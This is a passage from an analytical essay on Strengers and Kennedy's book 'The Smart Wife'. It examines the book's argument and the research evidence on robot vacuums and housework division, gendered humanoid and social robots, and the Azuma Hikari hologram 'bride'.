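# Cleaning robots, social robots and sex robots in "The Smart Wife" by Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy

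## What the authors mean by a "smart wife"

*The Smart Wife* is about machines that clean homes, run households, keep people company or provide sex. Its authors, the Australian researchers Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy, argue that designers and sellers have modelled many of these machines on an old-fashioned housewife, and that some of the resulting harm falls on real women. MIT Press published the book in September 2020 with the subtitle *Why Siri, Alexa, and Other Smart Home Devices Need a Feminist Reboot*.

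Strengers is a professor of digital technology and society at Monash University in Melbourne. She works on energy use and equity in connected homes, and since 2025 she has led a project on "cute" home helper robots. Kennedy is an associate professor of media and communication at RMIT University, also in Melbourne. She studies the place of technologies in the home, according to her page at ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making.

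*The Smart Wife* (Strengers and Kennedy, 2020) names four of its eight chapters after machines. Rosie is the robot housekeeper in the 1960s cartoon *The Jetsons*, and the chapter on Rosie also covers robot vacuum cleaners such as the Roomba. Pepper is a humanoid robot that talks with people, Alexa is Amazon's voice assistant, and Harmony is a sex robot from the American company RealDoll. Two later chapters discuss people's habit of treating faulty devices as silly women and the role of gadgets as toys for men, and the last chapter is a manifesto.

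### The terms and where they came from

In a review for *Tecnoscienza*, Linda Paxling of Lund University explains that "smart" here covers anything digital, internet-connected or robotic, while "wife" means the archetype of a person who takes on all the domestic responsibilities in a home. A smart wife is therefore a digital, connected or robotic device that does "wifework", the housework, care, emotional support or sexual attention traditionally expected of wives. Rachel Maines, a historian of technology who reviewed the book in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* (2023), compares the idea to Judy Syfers's 1971 feminist essay "I Want a Wife", in which Syfers listed the chores, childminding, shopping and sex that a wife was supposed to supply, and asked who wouldn't want one.

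The "wife drought", a phrase from the Australian writer and broadcaster Annabel Crabb, is the shortage of people willing to do all this unpaid. At *Who needs a wife?*, a Monash University panel with Crabb, Strengers and Kennedy, the organisers used the phrase to describe the situation of professionals whose jobs and families compete for their time and who need someone, or something, to relieve the pressure at home. Catherine Rottenberg (2020), reviewing *The Smart Wife* in Times Higher Education, notes that Strengers and Kennedy also point to falling rates of marriage and partnership, and to women's reluctance to define themselves through men. Rottenberg describes another substitute for the missing wife: low-paid care workers, mostly women and often immigrants or from ethnic minorities. A machine is therefore an alternative to a hired cleaner as well as to a husband who might do more.

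That husband was already central to the idea in 2015, when The Conversation published an article linking smart homes to Crabb's drought. It drew on an analysis of print and online articles about smart homes published since 2000, only a handful of which mentioned cooking, cleaning or laundry. Makers had sold earlier household technology, such as irons and refrigerators, as a way to free women's time. The smart home's promoters instead offered men more leisure, with features such as a fridge that could report how many cold beers it held. Some promotional writing openly compared the smart home to a wife. A computer magazine in 2000 joked that shouting "start dinner!" at the front door would fail unless the reader had a servile spouse, and then recommended a smart home system. The 2015 article concluded that households could now buy a "1950s-style wife" and spare men from doing more of the housework.

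Smart home publicity hardly mentions housework, but the quoted advertisements suggest why the product can still be called a wife. The home they offer greets its owner, dims the lights, puts on music and boils the kettle. It provides a wife's attentiveness but does not do the washing. Maines credits Strengers and Kennedy with a realistic account of how little robots can do. No device on sale when they wrote could fold a fitted sheet or change a nappy.

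In a passage that Maines quotes, Strengers and Kennedy call the American housewife of the 1950s, along with her British counterpart, the main prototype for the smart wife. They describe societies that still "ache with nostalgia" for this white, middle-class, heterosexual figure. The sitcom housewife influences products partly through fiction. Strengers said in Monash Lens' *Help or hindrance?* (2020) that roboticists and AI programmers quite often name science fiction as their inspiration.

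The prototype fits some markets better than others. Paxling reports from the book's first chapter that China had overtaken the United States in voice assistants, with more than half of the global market, and that products in China, India, Japan and South Korea tend to be modelled instead on a young, timid and sexualised woman or girl. One example is the Japanese hologram Azuma Hikari, a "bride character" with a schoolgirlish manner. A capable housewife and a timid girl have little in common except that both are meant to please. If Paxling's summary is right, nostalgia for 1950s America cannot explain the whole phenomenon, and the explanation must rest mostly on the more general claim that designers favour compliance.

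### The argument in five premises

The authors' reasoning runs through the whole book, but it comes apart into steps:

1. Society undervalues wifework, and most of it falls to women.
2. Mostly male teams build machines to do it.
3. They give those machines a compliant femininity, through a name, a voice, a body or a manner.
4. Users respond to that femininity. They warm to it, give it orders, and blame it when the device fails.
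5. The way people treat feminised machines affects how they treat women.

From these claims, Strengers and Kennedy conclude that smart wives, as companies now make them, hold back equality between the sexes. The last step in their argument, that rudeness to devices like Alexa carries over to women, is the most disputed, but much of their complaint does not depend on it. For example, in *Smart wife in crisis*, an essay from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, Strengers worries that a feminised digital workforce reinforces the belief that a woman's place is in the home, and that handing wifework to it avoids the question of whose job the work is.

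The argument uses different kinds of evidence at different steps. For the unequal load at home, Strengers and Kennedy rely on other people's statistics, such as the estimate that women do around 75 per cent of the world's unpaid care and domestic work, which Maines repeats without objection. For the makers, they use employment figures. *Male-Order Brides*, an excerpt adapted for Slate, puts men at over 75 per cent of American programmers in 2017 and at 77 to 83 per cent of technical staff at Apple, Facebook, Microsoft, Google and General Electric. These figures are now old, and they can't by themselves show why a team picked a particular voice, only who held the jobs.

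The claim that these devices display a compliant femininity rests mainly on reading what companies and journalists publish. Paxling lists content analyses of popular and trade articles and of promotional videos, along with interviews with Australian industry insiders. The underlying Australian project covered over 200 articles and pieces of marketing, 14 interviews with industry professionals, and visits to 31 households, according to *The 3Ps* (Strengers, Kennedy and colleagues, 2018), a report that Intel commissioned. Reading published material is a reasonable way to find out what sellers promise, but it is less good for finding out how buyers understand those promises.

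The household visits provide some evidence of how people respond to feminine machines. The researchers interviewed 42 people, usually at home, for between one and two and a half hours, had them lead a tour of their devices, and took photographs. Strengers recalled that when a voice assistant interrupted an interview, the residents would often apologise for "her" being glitchy or less clever than they had hoped. In *Protection, Productivity and Pleasure in the Smart Home*, Strengers, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) describe a woman they call Angela, a chief executive and single mother, who disliked having feminised voices do the cleaning and administration. She changed them to a man's voice so that her two young sons would not absorb the stereotype.

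The researchers state most of the sample's limits and say that the findings cannot be generalised. Most participants were early adopters or technology enthusiasts, nearly all had degrees, and most of those who disclosed their income had a high one. There were 25 men and 17 women, mainly in heterosexual couples. A further limit, which matters more for robots, is that none of the 31 households had a social robot or a sex robot, according to the list of devices in the 2018 report. Nine had a robot vacuum cleaner and eight had an Amazon or Google voice assistant. The authors can therefore draw on their own fieldwork to discuss life with a Roomba, but they depend on advertising, journalism and other scholars to discuss life with Pepper or Harmony.

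Strengers and Kennedy take much of their psychology from other scholars. They cite Clifford Nass and Corina Yen, who studied how people relate to computers and argue that an interactive system succeeds or fails according to whether people like it and how well it treats them. They also cite Sherry Turkle, a sociologist of technology, on the weakening boundary between people and machines. Their examples include American fighter pilots who nicknamed a stern female cockpit voice "Bitchin' Betty". None of this measures whether contempt for a device spreads to women, a claim Maines calls "purely conjectural".

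The Slate excerpt describes buyers of smart home devices as "more likely to be male", and Maines uses the same line from the book to suggest that men are shopping for a wife. *One reason people install smart home tech is to show off* (2018), an article in The Conversation about the household study, puts the male share of American buyers at 57 per cent. So small a majority is weak evidence that men are looking for a wife in these devices. The stronger evidence is that mostly men installed and managed the equipment in the households studied.

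### Does a dishwasher count?

In an interview for Digital Trends' *It's time to give Siri, Alexa, and other smart home devices a feminist reboot*, Kennedy defined a smart wife as any technology "designed to perform any kind of wifely role in the home". Whether a smart device qualifies therefore depends on its task. An internet-connected dishwasher qualifies, while an ordinary one does wifework but is not smart. The interviewer lists smart laundry machines and many kinds of kitchen appliances among the devices meant to lessen women's traditional work. A smart door lock probably doesn't qualify, since the researchers in the household study interpreted the men who installed security equipment as playing the protector.

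Most of the five premises, however, are about something other than the task. A connected dishwasher has no name, voice or personality. Nobody flirts with it, and if its owner mistreats it, the authors' account of feminised machines gives no reason to worry about women. Strengers told the same interviewer that the problem was not so much that the machine was a wife as "the type of wife she is", which points to manner and marketing. So the authors use "smart wife" in a wide sense, defined by the work, and in a narrow sense, in which the work comes with a compliant feminine character. Their argument about stereotypes depends on the narrow sense.

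Another complaint still applies to the wide sense of "smart wife", which is that handing chores to a gadget implies the chores were easy and worthless. The Ambient's *Voice assistants and ecosystems are here to save women time* defends such gadgets, arguing that smart speakers could spare women time and mental energy much as the washing machine and the dishwasher did. Whether they do is a practical question about hours and chores that has little to do with the sex of the voice.

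Even Rosie is hard to classify as a smart wife. Digital Trends quotes the book as saying "As far as smart wives go, Rosie has it all", yet Sofya Porfirieva (2021), in *Она* ("Her"), a review in a Russian philosophy journal, quotes the authors as saying that Rosie is absolutely not a wife. Both can be true in a way, because Rosie is a maid who does a housewife's work so that the human wife in the cartoon doesn't have to. But it shows how loosely the label is applied. Maines asks whether giving an industrial robot a feminine voice would change how people relate to it, and why one could exploit a robot that produces an orgasm but not one that produces a car. Part of the answer is that the authors are writing about homes, but that doesn't explain which feature of the machine does the harm.

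Porfirieva also objects to a line in the last chapter where Strengers and Kennedy call smart wives enslaved women. She asks whether treating a feminine voice and rough treatment as enough to make a device a woman risks defining women by their oppression. Strengers and Kennedy could reply that the line is rhetoric and that their concern is for people. Kennedy did tell Digital Trends that the point was not to protect robots' feelings.

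### The reboot and its critics

Strengers and Kennedy propose redesigning smart wives, which they call a reboot, and set out a nine-step manifesto for doing so. Paxling and Digital Trends together describe its main elements: vary or "queer" the machines' gender, bring more women into the industry and change who writes the code, build in affirmative consent (the standard that sex requires a clear, free and continuing yes), and adopt ethical guidelines. Porfirieva stresses that the authors would keep femininity and widen it, so that a machine could raise the standing of women and wives, instead of making devices neutral, as is usually proposed. They also consider it insufficient to swap a woman's voice for a man's, because the personality underneath may stay just as servile.

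Kennedy named "who gets to code" as one of the main steps. The 2015 article warned that enrolling more women in technical courses could perpetuate the same vision of the home, and asked the industry to treat skill in housework as a design resource. Strengers's wish to put anthropologists and sociologists on design teams partly addresses that warning. The working example in the interview is KAI, a chatbot that Jacqueline Feldman, whose background is in writing and literature, designed to steer users away from sexual suggestions and questions about its gender.

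Strengers and Kennedy consider getting rid of smart wives altogether, which they call divorce, but reject it mostly as unrealistic. In *Voice assistants*, an extract on Alexa, they argue that connected technology is now too entangled with capitalism to wish away, though they also reject smart wives "as a universally good idea" and object to the mining, waste and poorly protected labour behind them. The Institute for Gender and the Economy, which hosted a talk by the pair, reports their view that the devices are already in phones, televisions and speakers, and that pressure should fall on companies and regulators instead of customers. According to Porfirieva, they also argue that some owners find smart wives useful, treat them with respect and may even feel friendship or love for them.

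The entanglement argument works well for Alexa but poorly for Harmony, a sex robot that isn't built into televisions and belongs to what Monash Lens, reporting Strengers, called a niche market. A ban or boycott of sex robots, and of most social robots, would be feasible, so the case for redesigning them has to rest on the good they might do.

Rottenberg liked the book, finding its critique "trenchant – if somewhat predictable" and valuable for showing how new technology perpetuates an old contempt for housework and care. She called it pragmatic to reboot the smart wife rather than abolish it, and judged that the authors "make a good case that we need to try". Maines accepts that smart devices bring real dangers, such as stalking, identity theft and hacked microphones, but cannot see how a feminist reboot would reduce them.

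Maines is right about half of the programme where those dangers are concerned. Giving a device a queerer voice doesn't stop anyone from hacking its microphone. Ethical guidelines might, if a regulator enforced them, but then the enforcement would provide the protection, and a reader with no interest in feminism could support it. The reboot is more likely to change the stereotypes, since companies choose those and could choose differently. It would do the least about the imbalance "The Smart Wife" starts from, because a woman can go on doing most of the housework after the machine in her home has been redesigned to stop playing the housewife.

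## Cleaning robots and the division of housework

Rosie, the robot maid in *The Jetsons*, does the chores nobody else in the family wants. She cooks and cleans, scratches George Jetson's back and plays basketball with his young son. She is an old model, the only one the Jetsons could afford, but they grow so fond of her that they refuse an upgrade. In BroadAgenda's *Alexa and Siri?* (2020), Strengers writes that Rosie inspired the Roomba, the disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner that the American company iRobot launched in 2002. Strengers adds that owners commonly name their vacuums after Rosie.

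Colin Angle, who ran iRobot, gives a slightly different account. He told the technology magazine Stuff that people had been dreaming of such a robot since they saw Rosie, and that new acquaintances used to ask when iRobot would build one to clean their floors. But the early Roomba's navigation came largely from mine-hunting algorithms, and the company also drew on its industrial cleaning robots and its toys. In VentureBeat's *Sweeping changes*, Angle called the popular picture of a humanoid pushing an upright vacuum "profoundly wrong". So Rosie may explain why people wanted a Roomba, but she had little influence on how it looks or works.

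### One chore out of many

Strengers and Kennedy argue that a robot vacuum takes over one chore and leaves the others mostly to women. Because it can run every day, the household gets used to cleaner floors and starts to expect them. Somebody also has to install, connect, update and repair the robot. Researchers call this work digital housekeeping, and it usually falls to a man, who often enjoys it. Strengers and Nicholls (2018), in *Aesthetic pleasures and gendered tech-work in the 21st-century smart home*, found that men did most of it in the Australian homes they visited, and suggested that the smart home might mean "more work for father".

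Strengers and Kennedy worry that a man who spends his evening working on the home network has less time for the dishes. *When Smart Technologies Enter Household Practices* (Aagaard, 2022) quotes a prediction by Strengers and Nicholls that other members of the household may end up taking back traditional chores as the digital housekeeper gets busier. This would slightly reinforce the old division of labour.

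Vacuuming is a small part of housework. Fink, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, gave Roombas to nine Swiss households, visited them over six months and had them keep cleaning diaries. Only about 10 per cent of the cleaning tasks in those diaries involved the ordinary vacuum cleaner, while laundry, folding and ironing made up 23 per cent. Even a perfect robot vacuum would have left most of the recorded tasks for people to do. Women did 69 per cent of all the tasks recorded.

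### Cowan's stove

The phrase "more work for father" plays on *More Work for Mother*, Ruth Schwartz Cowan's history of American household technology. Cowan argued that machines sold as labour-saving left housewives with as much work as before, or more. *More work for Roomba?* (Coggins, 2022) uses the example of the cast-iron stove to explain how this happened.

Before the stove, a working-class American family ate stews cooked in a single pot over an open hearth. Men gathered and chopped the wood and kept the fire going. Women prepared the ingredients and hung the pot, which they could mostly leave alone. The stove burned charcoal or gas, so the men's part disappeared, while the women's part grew. A stove with an oven and several hobs needed constant watching, and because it could produce a roast, vegetables and a cake at the same time, families came to expect all three. Coggins also cites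 Joann Vanek's calculation that American women's hours of housework stayed roughly level from 1924 to 1974, even though washing machines and refrigerators arrived in those decades.

Coggins expects the Roomba to repeat the pattern. It gets stuck on cables, on stray clothes and between chair legs, so its owner must tidy before it runs and rescue it when it fails. It also misses corners, which its owner must still vacuum. Coggins bases this argument on earlier studies, with no new measurements. The analogy is weak because the stove eliminated the husband's chore and enlarged the wife's, whereas a robot vacuum takes on a chore that is usually the wife's and creates the kind of work husbands volunteer for. Cowan's history gives good reason to expect higher standards, but it doesn't show who will do the extra work to meet them this time.

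### Cleaner floors and whose time

Three studies link robot vacuums to higher standards of cleanliness. In *Robotic vacuum cleaners save energy?*, Nicholls and Strengers (2018) analysed smart home marketing and interviewed early adopters in Australia, and concluded that robot vacuums may raise expectations of cleanliness and use extra energy. For *My Roomba Is Rambo*, Sung, Guo and colleagues (2007) interviewed 30 enthusiasts from an online Roomba forum, who described noticeably cleaner homes. *Housewives or Technophiles?* (Sung, Grinter and colleagues, 2008), a larger survey, found that the number of households vacuuming every day rose from 22 to 37 with a Roomba, and the number vacuuming monthly or less fell from 46 to 22.

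Accounts disagree about whether cleaning robots save time. The forum enthusiasts told Sung's team that the robot saved them no time. They had to move it from room to room, and most of them cleaned its brushes and motors nearly every time they used it, which took about 15 minutes. Twenty-seven of the 30 had altered their homes to suit it. One threw out a shaggy rug, and another bought a new refrigerator with enough clearance underneath. Coggins relies on this study when he writes that owners often spend as long cleaning their floors as they did before they had the robot.

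A more recent trial at Oxford points the other way. In *Energy Demand Detectives*, Vrain and Wilson had ten British households keep a floor-cleaning diary for four weeks, then gave them a robot vacuum for four more. The average time people spent cleaning floors fell from about 3 hours 43 minutes to 1 hour 50 minutes. Including the robot's running time, cleaning time rose to about 10 hours 45 minutes, nearly three times as much as before. Expectations of cleanliness also rose. People spent some of the saved time on the vacuum's app, though less as they learned to use it.

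Those figures, the best available on the question, only partly support Strengers and Kennedy. Standards went up, as they predicted, but the Roomba did the extra cleaning itself, whereas the stove needed a cook standing over it. A higher standard makes more work for a household only if the robot can't meet it alone, and sometimes it can't. Several of the Danes whom Aagaard interviewed said their robot vacuums saved time but made them tidy up more, because a machine that runs so often needs a clear floor.

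The higher standard uses more electricity. Energy use rose in four of the five Oxford homes with results, and the true rise was probably larger because the researchers moved their one smart plug from the old vacuum to the robot, so they didn't measure any manual vacuuming during the trial.

Strengers and Kennedy's argument gets more support from what people did while the robot ran. Seven of the ten households prepared food, six did other chores, four mentioned leisure and three said they were supervising the robot. So at least part of the freed time went back into housework, as one would expect if vacuuming is a small part of it. But the trial lasted a month, when the robot was still a novelty, and the published results don't break down the hours by gender.

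The authors' own fieldwork can't fill that gap. Strengers and colleagues' study of 31 Australian households found that smart devices gave people "small conveniences" and chances to do two things at once, along with more digital housekeeping. Monash University's *Future tech lacks female smarts* reports that many of the households said the technology saved them time on cleaning and other things. The researchers did not measure the time saved, and most of the households had no robot vacuum.

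### Husbands with apps

None of these studies shows women's total hours of housework falling, but two contain some evidence that men take a larger share of the vacuuming.

Better evidence comes from Sung and colleagues' survey of 379 Roomba owners. The main users were 139 women and 132 men, an almost even split, although vacuuming has long been women's work. Of the 89 men among them who lived with someone else, only 27 had been responsible for the vacuuming before. The other 62 seem to have taken it on once they had a Roomba. These results call for caution because more than 90 per cent of the answers came through Craigslist in San Francisco, nearly half the owners counted as technical, and nobody asked the men's partners whether they agreed. The survey also doesn't record whether any of these men gave up another chore in exchange.

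In the Swiss diaries, men did 14 per cent of the ordinary vacuuming and 23 per cent of the Roomba runs. One man who lived alone may account for much of the difference, because he had vacuumed about once a month and then ran the robot daily. Women still did 67 per cent of the runs. One mother told Fink and colleagues that a Roomba is a vacuum cleaner, and her husband never vacuums. The researchers found that over the six months the robot did not get people to clean who hadn't cleaned before.

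Aagaard's interviews give the most detail about how couples divide this work. She visited 15 Danish homes in 2020 and spoke to 14 men and 12 women. In one couple, Adam had acquired a robot vacuum, a robot lawnmower and sensors that notified him when the plants needed water. He had never watered a plant before, but now he did it whenever a notification arrived, and he told Aagaard that he loved it. His wife Cecilie had stopped watering them altogether. Adam had taken over this work from her, although he seems to have liked running the system at least as much as having a clean floor.

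Other couples had the opposite experience. Erik said more technology had given him more of the technical tasks he had always done. Peter's household once owned a washing machine with online controls, but his wife did the laundry and never used them, though she liked getting a message when the wash finished. When asked directly, most participants said the division of work had not changed at all.

Aagaard adds that some digital housekeeping is a form of care, which the phrase "toys for men" would miss. John, whose wife Connie had painful joints and a poor memory, programmed a small cube so that one shake in the evening locked the front door, turned off the kitchen lights and drew the blind. Noticing what someone needs and arranging for it is usually women's unpaid work. But John also had control over the devices, since only he could configure them through his Google account, and he had taught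 the voice assistant to address him as "Lord and Master".

Nine of the 15 households came from Facebook groups for smart home enthusiasts, where only men responded. A study that recruits this way will tend to find men in charge of the gadgets. Most of the Australian volunteers were men too. Aagaard says her study can't determine how many hours each sex spends on manual and digital housework, and she asks for research that could. Until that research is done, the claim that digital housekeeping pushes chores back onto women is a plausible guess, and Adam is a counterexample to it.

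### What is feminine about a disc?

A Roomba has no face or womanly body and can't hold a conversation, so if anything makes it feminine, the obvious candidate is the name its owner gives it. Strengers is right about Rosie, which is the most popular name, with more than 200,000 robots, according to iRobot's *The Best Robot Vacuum Names for Your Roomba® Robot Vaccum*. The company's other favourites include Meryl Sweep, but also Dustin, Dirty Harry, Mr. Clean, Jarvis and Optimus Prime. Coggins cites a 2019 estimate of over 30 million domestic robots worldwide, so probably only about one Roomba in a hundred is called Rosie.

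It is also unclear whether most owners name their robots. Angle has said that more than 80 per cent do, a figure repeated in Jezebel's *Everyone Names Their Roomba. What Would You Name Yours?* But in the 2008 survey, only 87 of 379 had. In the nine Swiss homes, one woman named hers, calling it Elvis.

Owners who think of the robot as having a sex treat it as male at least as often as female. In the survey, 50 called it "he", 49 called it "she" and 33 used both, with no significant link to the owner's sex. The 16 forum enthusiasts who spoke of their Roomba in gendered terms all treated it as male, citing its shape and colour and the idea that technology is a man's world. Two women told Sung and colleagues that they said "he" because they liked the thought of a man doing the cleaning.

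These owners' behaviour doesn't fit the picture of a despised servant very well either. They worried about the robot when it got stuck and felt sorry for it, and some tidied the floor as a kind of thank-you. Sung's team wondered whether this near-guilt resembled feelings between master and servant. But the owners showed little sign of the blame that Strengers and Kennedy expect a faulty smart wife to attract. One owner in the survey complained that the Roomba "doesn't listen to me... like a man".

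People in the survey disagreed about the Roomba's sex, but they still tended to associate its job with women. Of the 87 who had given one as a present, 41 had given it only to women and 7 only to men, and this pattern held for both male and female givers. The Roomba therefore counts as a smart wife because of its role, and hardly at all because of its character. It is good evidence that people still think of cleaning floors as women's work, but it does little to show that designers have built a compliant woman.

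### The robots that build cars

Maines asks why the book never mentions the robots that have been making cars for decades. If there is something sinister in swearing at a home robot, she asks, does swearing at a factory robot put human car workers at risk? She recalls that her late father-in-law, a millwright, was certain that all machinery ran better the more colourfully he cursed it.

Strengers and Kennedy could answer that a robot that welds car doors does no wifework. They could add that welding had a wage before the robot came, so everyone could see that the robot was replacing something of value. Housework is mostly unpaid, although Coggins cites a 1977 estimate that American households generated about a third of the country's gross national product. A gadget that takes over unpaid work can therefore make that work look worthless more easily than a welding robot can make welding look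 worthless.

The reply is reasonable, but it concedes a point to Maines. If the trouble with a Roomba is that it makes housework look trivial, then it doesn't matter whether anyone is rude to it, and her example of her father-in-law stands. Her comparison would also make a useful experiment. If the same factory robot had a feminine voice in one plant and no voice in another, any difference in how workers treated it would have to come from the voice, since the task would be the same. In the home, a feminine voice and a "wifely" task usually occur together, so it is hard to separate their effects.

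### Rosie's return

The humanoid that Angle thought so impractical is now a serious commercial project. In September 2026 the technology writer John Koetsier devoted a podcast to whether the home of 2035 will contain one humanoid or ten specialised machines. His *2035 Homes* (Koetsier, 2026) lists 1X, Figure and Apptronik among the companies to watch. His guest, the investor Amber Atherton, argued that specialised devices may spread first, and treated folding laundry and loading the dishwasher as the chores everybody already talks about.

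In the Swiss diaries, laundry made up more than twice as many tasks as ordinary vacuuming, so a robot that could fold and iron would test Strengers and Kennedy's argument far more severely than the Roomba has. If it worked by itself, the hours women spend on housework might finally fall. If its maker had a remote worker steer it through the difficult parts, some of the housework would have passed to a hired stranger, as it does when a family employs a cleaner.

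Atherton herself wanted a robot to do her skincare and braid her hair, which she called a "feminine chore". Koetsier said that he had heard this from "zero other people". The exchange slightly supports Strengers and Kennedy's view that who designs and promotes these machines affects which chores they think of. But hair-braiding is something a woman does for herself rather than wifework, so a machine that did it would be closer to a lady's maid than to a wife.

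Because the Roomba is a disc, iRobot could let customers decide whether theirs was a Rosie or a Dirty Harry. A company that builds a humanoid robot must itself make some of the choices about gender when it designs the shoulders, waist and voice.

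## Social robots, Azuma Hikari and artificial companionship

Pepper is a white plastic humanoid about as tall as a seven-year-old, with large round eyes and a tablet on its chest. SoftBank, a Japanese technology company, introduced it in 2014 as a social robot, a machine that interacts with people through speech, gesture or expression. Although Pepper can't vacuum or cook, it can count as a smart wife because wifework also includes keeping people company and watching over them.

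### Why makers choose cuteness

Paxling writes that Strengers and Kennedy discuss how people can find a robot frightening or threatening when it is made too human. The idea goes back to the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori, who suggested in 1970 that people warm to robots as they become more humanlike, until the robots are almost convincing and become eerie. Many makers therefore stop well short of realism and aim for a cute, friendly robot. Some roboticists model the robot on a child so that people will want to take care of it.

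In *The Automated Heart* (2024), Helen Hester, a professor of gender and technology, examines Jibo, a robot with an even less human shape. Its makers billed the squat machine with a round, tilting head as the "world's first family robot" in a 2014 crowdfunding campaign. In the promotional video, Jibo reads to a little girl, takes photographs at a birthday party and reminds a grandmother that someone is coming to take her shopping. At the end, the girl strokes its face and says goodnight, and a heart appears on the screen, which Hester calls weaponised cuteness.

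Cuteness makes a machine seem harmless, and Strengers and Kennedy say designers give machines a housewife's manner for the same reason. But a wife looks after her husband, while an owner who dotes on the childlike Pepper is looking after the robot, and so behaves more like a parent than a husband.

Youth can also make a feminine machine more acceptable. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (Perugia and Lisy, 2022), a review of experiments on humanoid robots, describes a study by Powers and Kiesler in which 98 people watched videos of a robot giving health advice. Everyone said they would follow the advice of the childlike male version, compared with 91 per cent for both the adult male and the childlike female, and 50 per cent for the adult female. If this result holds more widely, a designer who wants people to listen to a feminine robot has a reason to make it childlike. That would fit the young,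 timid characters that Strengers and Kennedy find in Asian voice assistants.

### Does ambiguous gender help?

Paxling describes Pepper as ambiguous in gender, which should make it fit the smart wife pattern less closely. It is harder to establish whether people see it as ambiguous. *Exploring Gender-Expansive Categorization Options for Robots* (Seaborn, Pennefather and Kotani, 2022) cites a critical review of research on Pepper, which found that researchers' own ideas about gender may affect how participants see the robot and how the team analyses their answers. In one experiment covered by Perugia and Lisy's review, researchers showed 150 people a video of Pepper and varied its name and voice to make it male, female or neutral. The gender people see in Pepper may depend a good deal on who presents it to them.

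Seaborn and her co-authors also ran a small experiment. They showed 55 Americans pictures of four robots and asked them to place each one on a scale from masculine to feminine, or to choose a "robotic" gender or no gender. The researchers expected people to treat a childlike robot as genderless. Instead, 52 of the 55 placed the childlike humanoid, Diego-san, on the scale, on average very near the masculine end, although it had no gender markers and nobody had told them its name. Another humanoid, Bandit, came out almost exactly neutral, and the researchers couldn't say why. Pepper was not among the four, but the result suggests that giving a robot a child's body may not make it look neutral.

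Even if Pepper looks neutral, it may still be as obliging as any feminised machine. Hipólito, Winkle and Lie (2023), in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, argue that designers have to consider the robot's whole position in relation to people, not just its looks or "personality". Wagman and Parks (2021), in *Beyond the Command*, object more broadly to four common ways of thinking about robots (as tools, human companions, animals or slaves), partly because these tend to assume that people should dominate machines. They want designers to treat a machine as a potential equal.

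It is hard to see why a machine that feels nothing should be anyone's equal, and Kennedy has said that robots' feelings are not the point. If the worry is about women, making Pepper's gender ambiguous partly addresses it, because an obedient robot that nobody takes for a woman can't teach people much about how women should behave. But people can still object to the suggestion that a gadget can do a carer's job, whatever pronoun they use for Pepper.

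### Most humanoids look male or neutral

Feminine designs are less common among humanoid robots than a focus on smart wives might suggest. *The Shape of Our Bias* (2022), by Perugia, Guidi and colleagues, used pictures of the 251 robots in the ABOT research database and found that people saw the "vast majority" as neutral or masculine. *What is the ROBO-GAP dataset?* (2022) explains that 153 Italian participants each rated about 50 robots for age, masculinity, femininity and neutrality, so that at least 25 people judged every robot. TU Eindhoven's *How feminist do robots need to be?* (2022) adds that only a few looked feminine and none looked androgynous, meaning both masculine and feminine. Childlike robots were also uncommon, so Pepper's type is less typical than its fame suggests.

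Men in the study rated the robots as more feminine and younger-looking than women did. This slightly supports Strengers and Kennedy's interest in who designs these machines, though the raters were not designers.

Other research suggests that people assume a robot is male by default. *Gender and Robots* (2022), a literature review, reports a study in which people had to name a robot with no human features, and only 1 per cent gave it a woman's name. It also describes a hospital where high-status men were excited about a new robot and thought of it as a genderless machine. Women and lower-status men called it "he" and regarded it as entertainment for the men who had bought it.

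*Si los robots no tienen género, ¿por qué siguen reproduciendo estereotipos?* (2026) ("If robots have no gender, why do they keep reproducing stereotypes?"), by Iliana Ferrer, a researcher in Barcelona, describes a study of almost 400 online news items from seven Latin American countries. Masculinised robots appeared much more often than feminised ones, but feminised robots appeared more often in homes and tended to have ultra-realistic bodies with narrow waists, prominent lips and make-up. Ferrer points out that the study can't show who chose these features or why. It suggests, though, that Strengers and Kennedy, who write about the home, are looking where feminised robots are most visible.

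Perugia and Lisy reviewed 35 papers, with 3,902 participants in total, that compared versions of the same humanoid robot with different genders. They excluded sex robots. The robot's gender had no significant overall effect on how much people liked or accepted it, or on how competent they thought it was. Where gender did have an effect, it mostly elicited stereotypes. People saw female versions as warmer and better suited to "female" tasks.

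Gender alone made a significant difference to 22 of the 132 measured outcomes, compared with the six or seven expected by chance at the usual threshold. These effects came mainly from studies that used still pictures. Only 19 of the papers tested statistically whether participants had noticed the intended gender.

Even so, this is some of the best evidence for redesigning these machines. In BroadAgenda, Strengers says companies choose feminine personas partly because most people find a woman's voice comforting. If a robot's gender reinforces stereotypes without making anyone like the robot more, a company loses little by dropping the gender. Service work may be an exception, since Perugia and Lisy mention a later study in which customers found a female service robot more pleasing than a male one.

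### The bride in the glass tube

Azuma Hikari is a clearly female anime character who appears as a hologram in a glass tube about 30 centimetres high and 10 wide. The tube is part of Gatebox, a device that the Japanese company Vinclu put into mass production in 2019. Her stated age is 20, and Strengers and Kennedy describe her blue hair, short skirt, over-the-knee socks and high, giggling voice.

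The device keeps time, gives weather advice, adjusts the heating and cooling, and switches off the lights when its owner leaves. Most of its appeal, though, lies in the character's attention to him. She sends him messages such as "come home early" during the day, greets him excitedly in the evening, and remembers their anniversary.

Strengers and Kennedy's description of Hikari comes partly from the company and partly from their own judgment. They credit the phrase "bride character" to Hikari's creators and take the story of a lonely, hardworking young man from several promotional videos. They put "master" in quotation marks without saying who used it. "Schoolgirl-ish" and "coquettish" are their own words, and they also judge Hikari to be "an ideal smart wife (or girlfriend)". They say the company aims Gatebox at people who live alone, now the largest group of Japanese households, so the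 idea that the customer is a single man comes from the videos.

Hikari's makers call her a bride, so seeing her as one takes little interpretation. She is much stronger evidence than the Roomba that some designers have built a compliant woman. Like the smart homes in the advertisements, she offers attention more than housework, since a timer and a thermostat could do nearly all of her chores.

Strengers and Kennedy speculate that if Hikari is too good a companion, single people may stop looking for a human partner, and Japan's birth rate may fall further. They offer no data for this, and giving up on dating could easily be the cause rather than the effect, since a man who has already done so is a likely customer for a holographic wife.

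Strengers and Kennedy connect the birth rate to government policy by citing the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, who suggests that there is a push in Japan to present social and care robots such as Pepper as a way to redirect women's time towards having children. Seemingly, a woman who has a machine to help look after her relatives has more time for a baby. Pepper would then raise the birth rate, while Hikari would lower it by keeping men single. Robertson's point holds even if neither effect occurs, because it concerns what the promoters of robots want from women. A policy that treats care as women's work to be reassigned, without asking men to do more of it, is open to criticism whether or not the robots work well.

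### Who does the comforting

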